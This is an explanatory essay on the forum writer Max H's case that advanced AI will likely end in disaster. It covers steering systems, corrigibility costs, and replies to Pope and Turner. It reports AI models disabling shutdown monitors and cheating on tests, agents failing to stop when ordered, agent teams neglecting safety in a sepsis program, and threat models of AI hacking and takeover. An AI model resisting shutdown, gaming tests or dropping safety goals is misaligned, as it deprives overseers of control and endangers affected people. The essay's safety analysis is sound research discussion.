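# Max H on why AI is likely to end in disaster and why alignment is hard

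## Who is Max H, and what position does the writing defend?

Max H is a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity takes place. Max H thinks it probably will. After reading the forum for over a decade without posting, Max H became an active contributor in February 2023 and began defending the pessimistic view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the leading writers of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Max H has described how people could combine safe software components into a dangerous system, and later defended Yudkowsky's record against critics who think events have made his views outdated. Max H is not Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who wrote the novel *Crystal Society*, and says so on the forum profile.

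In *A decade of lurking, a month of posting*, Max H explained the decision to start posting in April 2023. Max H had followed Yudkowsky's public writing for about ten years, "nodding along in silent agreement with just about everything he says," but then a run of popular posts on AI struck Max H as "fundamentally confused", above all the ones rejecting some or all of Yudkowsky's picture. Max H considered whether Yudkowsky was wrong and the forum had noticed, but found the critics' case weak. Max H admits that the post doesn't argue for any of this, and gives finding out whether Max H was the one missing something as one reason for joining in.

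When a reader asked what the confusions were, Max H named two. Many people assume that intelligent systems of the near future will look like the neural networks researchers train today. Many also accept two standard ideas, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, without working out their full implications. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and staying switched on.

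Another reader worried that a post like this would discourage people with un-Yudkowskian ideas, since even a wrong idea can help the field once refuted. Max H replied that people should keep posting such ideas, but thought nobody was pushing back on them.

### The view Max H took over

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) substantially surpasses people at all of it. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for solving it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect failure, he writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment," and he would settle for an AGI that carried out one superhuman feat of engineering with a less than fifty percent chance of killing over a billion people.

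MIRI's writers give several reasons for thinking even this is out of reach at present. Nobody knows how to write down what people want in a form that a very capable machine could safely pursue, or how to put a chosen goal into a trained system. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well, but the network may pursue something other than what they were scoring. For almost any goal, a capable system will do better with more resources and with no one able to switch it off, so it has a reason to gain power over people. If it succeeds, MIRI's writers expect no second attempt, so AI developers couldn't learn from the failure as bridge builders learned from bridges that fell down.

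MIRI adds in a later summary, *The Problem*, that AI progress will not stop at the human level and that human-level systems are likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. The summary also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and in April 2024 put the existential risk above 50%. Max H's own estimate is higher than either of Hinton's.

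Max H refers readers who want a longer version of these arguments to the 2021 MIRI conversations, in which Yudkowsky and Soares debated more optimistic researchers, including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, largely by text chat. Max H sides with Soares and Yudkowsky "more or less entirely" and claims no originality. MIRI published the debates with few cuts, and they can be frustrating to read. In the follow-up thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, one commenter complained that Yudkowsky kept describing what he actually expected to happen while Ngo gave optimistic answers meant to balance him, so the two never quite compared forecasts.

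Max H stated the position most briefly in a 2024 comment, reporting short timelines (expecting AGI soon) and writing that "the default outcome from ASI being developed is swift human extinction." In another comment, Max H objected to calling misaligned AIs evil, because a powerful system could wipe people out without spite, to avoid being shut down or as a side effect of some enormous plan.

### The contest essay

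Max H put the whole case together on 29 May 2023 in *Without a trajectory change, the development of AGI is likely to go badly*, an entry in a competition run by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. According to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), the organisers planned to divide $225,000 among six winners and wanted novel considerations that might change their views on AI. The essay didn't quite fit that aim, because Max H disclaims originality in it.

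The contest posed two questions. The first was whether anyone would develop AGI by 1 January 2043. Max H put the probability above 95%, with a significant share of it falling before 2033. The second was how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Max H put this above 90%, provided that the world does not mount a drastic, well-aimed and internationally coordinated effort to slow AI down. Open Philanthropy's question did not include that condition, so the estimate roughly answers it only because Max H thinks such an effort very unlikely.

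Max H argues that building a mind can't be harder than what evolution has already done. The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, roughly what a low-end laptop uses, and evolution produced it by blind trial and error, under biological constraints that engineers working in silicon don't share. Once researchers have worked out the brain's algorithms, Max H expects it to be fairly straightforward to run them on thousands or millions of watts. A single rack of servers can draw 20 kilowatts, as much as a thousand brains. Max H also argues that small changes in design might bring large gains, because people vary widely in ability despite having nearly the same hardware and nearly the same "training data", counting both evolutionary history and a lifetime of experience.

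Max H answers the objection that evolution had billions of years by pointing out that humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only millions of years ago. Either the basic algorithms were already present in other mammals, in which case they are simple and scale up well, or evolution made the important changes in a comparatively short time. This is a decent reason to think that human-level AI is possible and not absurdly difficult, but a much weaker reason to expect it before 2043, since a few million years is short only by evolution's standards.

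Max H is also unconvinced by arguments that AI will hit a limit. Even if someone shows that current methods will improve slowly or run out, one new method would be enough to break the forecast. The limits set by physics are far too high to be reassuring. Arguments from computational complexity don't help much, because they tend to assume that a machine must solve a hard problem exactly and in every case. For example, no program can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually halt, but the answer for a particular program is often easy to find. These are good replies to anyone who claims to have proved a limit, but they don't show that a new method is coming. Max H's case for that rests on a general expectation that the field will keep making discoveries.

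Max H observes that governments, corporations and skyscrapers all exist because some person or small group decided they should. Max H then imagines a smart person with what developers routinely give an AI system, an internet-connected computer on a planet full of industry. This person is also a top-tier malicious hacker who thinks ten times as fast, works on ten times as much in parallel and remembers most of the academic literature on computer security. Max H thinks a system with these abilities could bring down most critical infrastructure, whether because it wanted to, because doing so served some other goal, or because people told it to. In Max H's view, human attackers are a poor guide to the danger because the best security minds mostly take academic jobs and publish papers. A comment by Max H on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum makes the general point that computer security offers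 many contests in which whoever can "throw the most intelligence at a problem wins."

The hacking example is much stronger than the skyscraper example. Max H concedes that a person who decides to build a skyscraper still needs thousands of others to put it up, and an AI with a comparable project would need helpers or machines of its own, while hacking requires neither. But a collapse of infrastructure, though terrible, isn't extinction, and Max H says little about how AI would get from one to the other beyond remarking that the possibilities grow as it moves from "bits" into "atoms". A reader who doubts the 90% figure could reasonably start with this gap in the argument.

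The last premise is that human values may have little or no influence on the goals of the first superhuman AGIs. A system could be superhumanly good at steering the world toward some outcome without having recognisable values of its own, even if one of its components understood human values perfectly. If such systems are easy to point at a goal, part of the alignment problem is easy, but there is still no guarantee that the first people to build one will choose the right goal. The situation is worse if the systems are hard to direct.

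Max H thinks people miss this because they see too much of themselves in language models, the networks behind chatbots. A model such as GPT-2, an early one from OpenAI, receives tokens rather than written words. Tokens are whole numbers from a list of about 50,000, and a simple separate component translates them to and from text. For these models, "red" is 445 and "bird" is 6512. To show how strange this is, Max H took a published experiment in which researchers made GPT-2's replies more loving by adding a "love" signal to its internal activity, and reprinted the prompts and replies as bare lists of numbers. A person's concept of a red bird comes from sensory experience that red birds helped to cause, and the brain does the translating itself.

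The token numbers alone prove little, since a brain's nerve impulses look just as alien on paper. Max H's main point is about how the symbols come to be connected with the world, and Max H grants that the models have connected them well enough to reason correctly about what words mean. So the comparison is a fair warning against assuming that humanlike text comes from a humanlike mind, but the token lists don't show whether the model's goals are alien too.

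Max H thinks these premises together make catastrophe "over-determined", and that people will build powerful systems and shortly afterwards lose control of them for good. The argument is weakest in its claim that human values "may" play no role in an AGI's goals. That is a claim about what could happen, but to support a probability above 90%, the argument needs a claim about what would usually happen.

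### What would have to change

Max H calls a pause on giant AI experiments a good start but thinks a complete shutdown would be better. Max H argues that licensing and monitoring the largest training runs would probably not slow progress for long. Human brains show that 20 watts is enough for dangerous thinking, so as algorithms improve, the limit on unlicensed computing would have to be well below what it took to train GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or even its predecessor GPT-3.

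Max H isn't sure what minimum set of measures would be enough. The only set Max H describes as sufficient comes from fiction. In dath ilan, a civilisation invented by Yudkowsky, the authorities have held public computing hardware at about the level of the 1980s while a secret global project works on an aligned superintelligence. One official can, under certain conditions, destroy every networked computer on ten seconds' notice. Max H doesn't expect Earth to manage anything similar in time, and cites the response to COVID, when many governments imposed restrictions that were drastic, badly aimed and ultimately ineffective. Max H values technical research, but expects there won't be enough time for work that depends on studying the most advanced running systems, and would rather treat the whole problem as one of system design, computer security and global coordination.

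The essay got little response, and the contest page on the EA Forum lists it with one point and no comments. On LessWrong, Max H remarked on the lack of engagement and asked people who had read at least a third of the essay to leave a mark saying so. Max H still puts it first among the posts they are proud of, and doesn't mention a prize.

### The dialogue with Oliver Habryka

Later in 2023, Max H and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, published a fuller discussion in a dialogue called *Trying to deconfuse some core AI x-risk problems* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). They wanted to go over the basic case without relying on long chains of earlier writing. Max H complained that most recent results concern minds below the human level and are a "very interesting distraction" from the main argument. He argued that once something smarter than people exists, "literally everyone drops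 dead shortly afterwards", unless a great deal has gone right beforehand. This is a bold position, since discounting experiments on today's systems as evidence against the pessimistic case means discounting them as evidence for it too.

The comments focused on what the dialogue calls Lawfulness, the idea that a system is capable exactly to the degree that it embodies certain mathematical truths of logic, probability and rational choice. Coherence theorems partly support this idea by showing that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, such as being able to rank any two options, behaves as if it were maximising a single numerical score. One reader liked the idea but wanted it made exact, asking which properties count as lawful and whether anyone can show that capability requires them or that danger follows from them.

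The answer was that nobody had shown it, and that the danger doesn't depend on it anyway. People would want only a small fraction of the large effects a powerful agent could have on the world, so an agent chosen without great care will probably be dangerous. The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who claims to have a method for building a safe one. A reader proposed an agent design that leaves some options unranked and so might allow people to shut the agent down. The reply was that anyone able to build such an agent could just as easily build an ordinary one with complete preferences.

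Another reader rejected the shift in the burden of proof. The orthogonality thesis implies that a powerful mind with bad goals is possible, but not that one is likely. Developers don't choose goals at random. They can give a system weak built-in leanings, train it on human preferences and keep adjusting it until it fits, and this reader thought that even a little such information would make safety the default. The objection is strong against the counting argument, which works only if the choice of goals is almost random. It is weaker against the contest essay, where Max H already allows that one component may understand human values perfectly and worries about the system that people build around it.

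## How could safe parts make a dangerous system, and what would it cost to keep it correctable?

In the contest essay, Max H worries about the system that people build around a model. This worry comes from an earlier post, *Steering systems* (April 2023). Max H wrote that post for readers who know the pessimistic case and disagree with it, to show that things could still go badly even if alignment research and AI governance succeed far better than expected.

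A steering system is a running system that picks actions leading to a specified outcome. A dangerous one does this in the real world, and better than a smart human with the same actions available. Max H uses Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable levels, as an example of a steering system. Level 1 and level 9 both steer toward checkmate, but level 9 is much better at it, so how well a system steers is separate from what it steers toward. Neither level is dangerous, because both can only make chess moves. Max H expects people to give future systems as many kinds of action as those systems can use.

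The argument starts from three assumptions. The first is that someone could in principle build a system able to rearrange most of the matter in the universe almost arbitrarily. The second is that abilities only slightly beyond human level may be enough for this, or that some systems could improve themselves to the level required. The third is that people may well build and run such systems fairly soon, without much control or understanding, and with consequences they will regret and can't undo. A sceptic can accept the first two and still object that the third contains most of the conclusion.

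### How the tree search works

Max H then sketches a system with four parts. The action set (A) is everything the system can do at the start, for example everything a program can do with a web browser. The world modeler (W) takes a situation and an action, and predicts the new situation and the actions that will then be available. The evaluation function (E) gives any situation a score. The pruning heuristic (P) decides which of the possible actions are worth exploring, and whether to carry them out or only to predict their results. A short program joins them in a loop:

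1. E scores the current situation, and the whole search stops if the score is above a target.
2. Otherwise, P looks at the situation, the available actions and E, and returns a few promising actions.
3. W predicts what each of these will lead to. If the system has actually carried out the action, W uses what happened to correct its prediction.
4. The loop starts again from each new situation, so the search spreads out like the branches of a tree.

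Each part could be a neural network, an ordinary program or even a person, as long as it does its job at least as well and as fast as a human. Max H lets the reader assume that every part is transparent and harmless on its own. He offers the design as an illustration and doesn't claim it would be a good way to build a real system.

Max H gives no figures, but an example with invented numbers illustrates how much a single part can matter. If P proposes ten plans of 20 steps each, W has to make about 200 predictions. Without P, if each step has ten options, there are 10^20 possible paths, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need more than 3,000 years.

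The accuracy of W matters too. If W is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it will get a whole 50-step plan right about 8% of the time (0.95^50). At 99% per step, the figure is about 60%. So a gain of four percentage points in this one part, with no other change, makes the system nearly eight times as likely to foresee the whole plan correctly. These numbers exaggerate the difference, because a real system could carry out a few steps, see what happened and plan again. But a better W would still let it look further ahead before it had to act.

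This is why Max H thinks such a system could suddenly become dangerous. Someone might swap in a better W or P, give the system more time or computing power, or try a bad E, assuming they can always switch it off. In Max H's view, a single researcher at an AI company could do any of these things, and no part would need to become deceptive or develop its own goals.

Progress in alignment doesn't remove the problem. Max H points out that if researchers learn to write down a goal exactly and build a system that pursues it faithfully, they also make it easier to build the same system with a bad goal, and that many bad goals are simpler to write down. A goal that favours worlds full of tiny molecular squiggles is probably much shorter than one that captures what people value. This seems right, but someone still has to supply the bad goal, and better methods should make people less likely to do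 so by accident. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on many people being able to build these systems and nobody being able to stop the careless ones. Max H expects this, and sees little hope in regulation.

### The planner and the physical world

Max H says that P does most of the program's work, so it may not be a harmless part. Max H compares P to a person who is asked for ten plans and the first step of each. Answering doesn't make that person want to carry out the plans. But Max H also allows P to be an agent built from a language model, and says that the better P gets, the more it looks like a strategic planner. A P like that is already most of a steering system, and the rest of the program mainly acts on its advice. So the example shows that a skilled planner with no goals of its own can become dangerous once someone connects it to a web browser. That is worth knowing, but less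 surprising than the idea that harmless parts add up to a dangerous whole.

P also receives E as an input, so if developers had trained P to refuse destructive goals, it would have the information to refuse this one. The builder could get around this by using a different planner or splitting the job into requests that each look innocent, but then the danger depends on what the builder does as well as on how the parts fit together.

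The argument also depends heavily on Max H's intuition that rearranging the physical world is easy in an absolute sense. Max H thinks the laws of physics allow much more than the rules of chess do, and that the tree contains catastrophic plans "not too deep" down, involving nanotechnology, biotechnology, computer viruses or deception. On this view, the truly dangerous strategies are only slightly beyond human ability. Max H acknowledges that other people think these strategies would require far more ability, suggests that this may be the real disagreement, and says the post was not meant to argue for the intuition.

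Longer plans require higher accuracy at each step. In the invented example, W would need to be right 99.975% of the time at each step to have the same 60% chance of foreseeing all of a 2,000-step plan. If the dangerous plans are short, a small improvement could make them feasible. If they are long and depend on chemistry or biology that nobody has worked out yet, the system would have to run experiments, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice. Computer viruses fit the short-plan case much better than nanotechnology does.

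### Does agency come from glue code or from training?

Max H observed in 2023 that training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars, while one developer could write the script that turned it into an agent. Max H concluded that most of the agency came from this "relatively tiny bit of glue code". A companion post, *“Aligned” foundation models don't imply aligned systems*, calls the phrase "aligned model" a type error. A commenter on that post suggested that developers might instead train the models themselves to pursue goals.

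Developers have since done a lot of both. They now call the glue code a harness or scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and controls when it retries or stops. The harness still makes a large difference. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran the same models in different harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of the tasks in a harness called OpenHands and only 30% in one called PI, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from 49% to 60%. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, looked at published results on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix faults in real software. The best and worst harnesses were 19.4 percentage points apart with the same model, close to the 22.8 points between the best and worst Claude models with the same harness.

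*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a more dramatic case. A single agent spent 20 minutes and $9 making a computer game that didn't work. With the same model and prompt, a harness that ran several agents produced a working game. But it took six hours and $200, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time and spending rather than the arrangement of agents.

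There is also good evidence for training. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, newer Claude models raised the score of mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, from 52.8% to 76.8%. Hu and colleagues found that more elaborate harnesses help less with this kind of repair as models improve. OpenHands beat the simple harness by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. But on more open-ended work, such as writing a program from scratch, only the strongest models consistently benefited from the elaborate harness.

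It is also unclear how far training can replace the harness. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a small model that matched a frontier model on tests with very long inputs after training in a bare-bones harness. But *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports that a model trained to reproduce what a harness achieved through repeated calls fell short, and that changing the training data or training for longer didn't close the gap.

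How agents respond to failures is the most useful evidence on whether their agency lies in the model or the harness. Li and colleagues examined 192 responses to failures in matched runs and found that the model had initiated 180 of those responses. The harness mattered mostly because it determined whether the model received information about the failure. For instance, PI sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung waiting for a command that never finished.

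Max H was right that one developer can greatly change what a system can do without retraining the model, and the results on open-ended work suggest that this will remain true of strong models. But most of the agency no longer seems to come from the glue code. Today's models already diagnose problems and change course, so they are poor examples of parts that do nothing until someone connects them. The parts also don't combine as smoothly as in his sketch. When Hu and colleagues added a component that shortened an agent's record of its earlier work, scores on the program-writing test fell by about four or five points.

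### Planning or trial and error?

A discussion under the companion post also questioned whether explicit planning is the best way to steer toward an outcome. A commenter suggested that a company can act against its customers' interests even when every employee is trying to serve them, much as a system might be unsafe despite having safe parts. Max H accepted the comparison as an illustration of that point but disliked it as a model of superintelligence. Max H argued that although companies have plenty of resources, a single chief executive who explicitly picks the key actions can steer toward a particular outcome better than the organisation as a whole.

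The commenter replied with the example of an imaginary gym chain that gets half its revenue from members who no longer turn up. The chief executive sets a target for reducing the time staff spend on calls, so employees add a phone menu and keep testing versions of it. The company also has a target for cancellations, and tends to undo any menu change that increases them. Eventually members who want to leave face a maze of phone options that nobody decided to build. The commenter thought it would protect revenue better than anything the chief executive could have designed.

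Max H answered that executives can think of a confusing phone menu themselves, and that companies often trick customers on purpose. Max H added that someone who knew what outcome they wanted could skip much of the testing. The commenter had worked at a startup where a founder deliberately copied other companies' tricks, and said this usually drove customers away without bringing in much money. In tree-search terms, the commenter expected a company whose P was "try things at small scale and repeat what works" to beat even a person with a very good model of the world.

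Max H and the commenter turned out to disagree less than it had seemed. Max H agreed that trying things locally is generally a good strategy, but pointed out that someone has to decide to hire people and let them experiment. Thinking explicitly about the organisation's strategy should therefore help, or at least do no harm, if someone does it correctly and at the right level of generality. The commenter agreed, but thought the claim depended heavily on what "the right level" meant.

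If the commenter is right, a dangerous system would have to learn by acting, rather than work everything out in advance. That would slow it down in a factory or a laboratory, but much less in software, where it could run thousands of trials at once. The commenter also thought that companies are bad at reaching arbitrary goals but very good at gaining control of a lot of resources. This isn't very comforting, since MIRI's writers expect a misaligned AI to gain resources too.

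### The corrigibility tax

In *Paying the corrigibility tax*, published on 19 April 2023, Max H asked how to make the same design corrigible, meaning that it would let its operators correct it or shut it down. Max H took Yudkowsky's list of rules for building a limited and controllable AI, which appears in the online fiction *planecrash*, and tried to turn each rule into a change to the tree search.

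One rule is mild optimization, which means looking for an adequate solution rather than the best one. Max H would make E as simple as possible, so that it passes or fails most situations and passes a great many of them. The system would also have to find several quite different acceptable outcomes and choose one at random before acting. The drawback is that operators could use the system only for tasks whose success they can define precisely in advance.

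The low-impact rule calls for solutions with few side effects. Before each action, the system could measure how different the predicted world is from the present one, and refuse to act if the difference is too large. It could also predict what would happen if it did nothing more after the action, and stop if things would go wrong. Both checks require extra predictions and a W that people can understand, and Max H doesn't think they capture the whole idea. One reason from the comments under the post is that writing a program in a browser changes only a few kilobytes on a server, but gives the system a new action, running the program.

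Under operator-looping, people do any vital thinking they can. The system could pause the whole search to ask for advice, and people could check some of E's scores. In the invented example with 200 predictions, asking a person about one in ten, at ten minutes each, would add more than three hours. Max H also suggests giving slightly higher scores to outcomes that the system reached with human help, though this might lead it to ask for help it doesn't need.

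In whitelisting, operators list the subjects the system may deal with, and a second language model checks whether each plan stays within them. This adds a check at every step and rules out good plans that use anything not on the list. A related rule forbids the system from modelling other minds in detail. Max H thinks this rule might be easy to apply, but would make the system much less useful and might rule out the most capable models.

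Max H left several rules "as an exercise", including the one about being able to switch the system off, which is a large gap in a post about corrigibility. Max H explains that some of these rules seemed straightforward and others had no good solution yet, and admits to not having spent much time on the details. Max H concludes that corrigibility may be practical for systems at or slightly above human level, but that a corrigible system will either be much less capable than the original or take longer to build to the same capability. Max H didn't measure this loss, the corrigibility tax, and thinks it may still be less of a burden than solving alignment completely.

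The whole proposal depends on the assumption that no part has goals of its own. Max H made the same assumption in *Steering systems*, but there it was a concession to optimists, to show that the system could be dangerous even so. If the language model that plans and the one that checks the plans both had goals of their own, the checks would provide little protection.

### Is the tax necessary?

Hudson (2025) proves in *Corrigibility Transformation* that, under certain conditions, designers can make almost any goal corrigible without reducing performance. The designer first lets the agent refuse a correction without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent one. The designer then scores each action as if the agent had refused any correction, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent chooses actions only by this immediate score, so it has no future plans to protect.

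In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile where it may receive an order to shut down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going straight to the target and ignoring any order is worth 10 points, while detouring first to disable the order is worth 9. Under the new scoring, going straight is still worth 10, and accepting the order adds 0.1. The best choice is now to go straight and shut down if the order comes.

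Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the new goal, this fell to 1%. That made the models easier to stop, but they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time.

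The proof covers only goals that don't value their own survival. It assumes that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has, and it compares performance only until someone asks for a correction. It doesn't address harm the agent causes before anyone steps in. The proof solves much of an exercise that Max H left open, but it doesn't make human advice faster or let a system work outside its whitelist. Max H's tax may really come from the system's caution, with the off switch itself adding very little.

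Other recent work fits this reading. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which Nayebi presented at a workshop in January 2026, gives a formal solution that ranks deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact above the task. The agent in the proof waits for human approval whenever it can, which is safe but slow, and Nayebi says the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a different design, which trains agents not to care how long they keep running. Such an agent will pass up a longer run however much good it could do with the extra time, so the loss has no upper limit. Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as people claim, partly because an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be a disaster.

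Current agents usually stop when someone tells them to, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven models during coding work and found that they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. These agents could check a digital signature to verify that a request came from their operator. Without that check, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop 23% of the time on the same benchmark, compared with 0% with it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to stop only 4% of the time without the check, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests that the researchers had hidden in its files.

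A signature check is a small addition to the glue code, and it made a large difference for most of the models with little apparent downside. But it only verifies who is asking. In the tests based on real developers' conversations, 61% of the times the agent failed to stop, it had already confirmed that the request was genuine.

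## What does training a model show about the system built from it?

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner (who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout) think pessimists misunderstand how engineers train neural networks. Max H replied to both in the spring of 2023, arguing mainly that facts about training don't settle what happens once people build something out of the trained network.

### Pope on evolution

Pope argues against the sharp left turn, Soares's hypothesis that AI capabilities will suddenly generalise widely while alignment fails to keep up. People often defend the hypothesis by pointing to human history. Evolution took millions of years to build the human brain, then human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. On this view, training might likewise produce something inside a network that learns far faster than the training process does.

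Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human explosion differently. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn dies with them, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. Humans also pass on knowledge through culture. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation. Pope estimates that culture moves about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives them.

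AI developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, and they don't run billions of steps of learning inside it only to delete the result. To reproduce the failure seen in evolution, they would have to build a second learner inside the first, give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the first, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares the pessimists to people who worry about car safety because a company that used landmines as hubcaps made cars that kept exploding.

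This is a strong argument against the analogy, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump for some other reason. Pope acknowledges that AIs could cause one by speeding up AI research or by seeking out their own training data. Both processes look rather like culture, which Pope partly grants, but he expects a smaller jump because neither would recover as much previously wasted learning as culture did.

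He also expects alignment methods to keep working after the jump in capability. He compared eight of them with eleven recent advances in capability, and didn't expect any pair to interfere catastrophically. For instance, adding a component that looks up documents might disrupt the settings for training a model on human feedback, but engineers could find new settings. He made an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He had not tested this forecast, and he urged researchers to do so. According to *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the essay won first prize in the Open Philanthropy contest that Max H also entered.

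### Turner on reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries different actions and receives a numerical score, called a reward. Training adjusts the program's network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many people assumed that a clever enough agent trained this way would come to want reward itself, and might seize control of the source of the reward.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disagrees. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers the reward without the task to the task without the reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot was never thinking about the button, the presses don't teach it to care about the button. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it would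 still have no reason to want it pressed.

Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward needn't make reward their overriding aim. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and they don't make that their overriding aim. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably comes with it. If the only reward is for reaching a red object, agents that want reward, agents that want to reach the goal and agents that want red things all score equally well. An agent that cares about tidying also has a reason to avoid getting hooked on the reward button, since it would then stop tidying.

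Turner does think some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expects capable agents to care about it a little. He said he had not yet analysed what changes when developers start with a language model and then apply RL, which is how they now build the leading models.

### Is "aligned model" a type error?

Max H replies to Pope in *"Aligned" foundation models don't imply aligned systems*. He thinks alignment is a property of agents or systems, and a model is usually only a component of one. Calling a model aligned is therefore usually a type error, a programmer's term for using the wrong kind of thing, such as trying to divide a word by a number.

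The simplest system someone can build from a model runs the model once and returns the output. Max H calls this the "trivial" system. With a language model, that output is a single token. The "trivial++" system adds that token to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is finished. Someone who sends one request to a chatbot service is using a trivial++ system.

Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to carry out tasks, goes well beyond this. Max H listed three ways to improve it: use a better model, give it more tools, or write better code and prompts around it. Only the first requires training. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Max H agreed that RLHF stopped GPT-4 from saying impolite things in the trivial++ system, but wasn't sure that it would make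 a destructive "Chaos-GPT" harder to build than a benign "Order-GPT".

Max H thought that most of Pope's eight methods were useful for building or understanding models, but that none of them obviously helped with the systems people would build around those models. He accused Pope of assuming either that a system made from aligned models must be aligned, or that people would build only trivial systems, and wrote that events had already refuted both assumptions. Auto-GPT did refute the second, but it was poor evidence against the first because, as Max H admitted, no program of this kind seemed to work very well yet.

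The commenter who suggested training models directly to pursue goals objected that aligning the model would then matter again. Max H answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had always worried more about agent-like systems, such as the game-playing program MuZero, and that even if language models were dangerous on their own, more complex systems could be more dangerous. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if a model has learned to pursue goals, it makes sense to ask whether those goals are good. Max H partly accepts this in a footnote, allowing that a goal-seeking process might form inside a large enough model but expecting less exotic failures to come first.

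Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that every leading lab is scaling up RL, so the phrase "aligned model" makes more sense than it did in 2023. But Max H's main point was that an aligned model isn't enough, and researchers can test that claim.

### Well-behaved agents in a team

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. They used five Anthropic models, two software tasks and ten tasks that involved writing consulting proposals. No agent had a hostile role or a secret aim. Each task had a safety goal and a business goal that could not both be met.

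In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Treating those 27 costs $108,000, or $1,080 averaged over all 100 patients, which exceeds the limit even before counting the other 73.

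A single agent made this trade-off itself, while in the team a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability didn't always widen the gap, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

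Much of the trouble came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and when they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. On the sepsis task, peer review didn't close the gap, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told reviewers to focus on safety, and a group chat helped only partly. The only reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and to put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file.

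The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one, which a reader could dispute when the goals conflict. It still supports Max H on an important point, because nobody could have predicted the teams' behaviour by testing one agent. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Jones and colleagues that is closer to the danger Max H had in mind. In that work, attackers combined individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither model could reliably do alone.

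The sepsis teams neglected a safety goal because no agent was responsible for it. That is a more ordinary failure than the one in *Steering systems*, where the tree search steered skilfully toward a terrible outcome. The remedy was also the kind of ordinary engineering that Pope expected to work, and it needed no retraining. It worked because the agents did pursue the safety goal once one of them was responsible for it, so the models' own training still mattered a great deal.

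### The people who want reward

Max H replied to Turner on 15 May 2023 in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*. Max H accepted Turner's two main claims as true and important, but restated them more narrowly. In this version, running a network trained with current RL methods doesn't necessarily give you a system that acts to maximise reward. Max H found this more obvious and less interesting than Turner's version.

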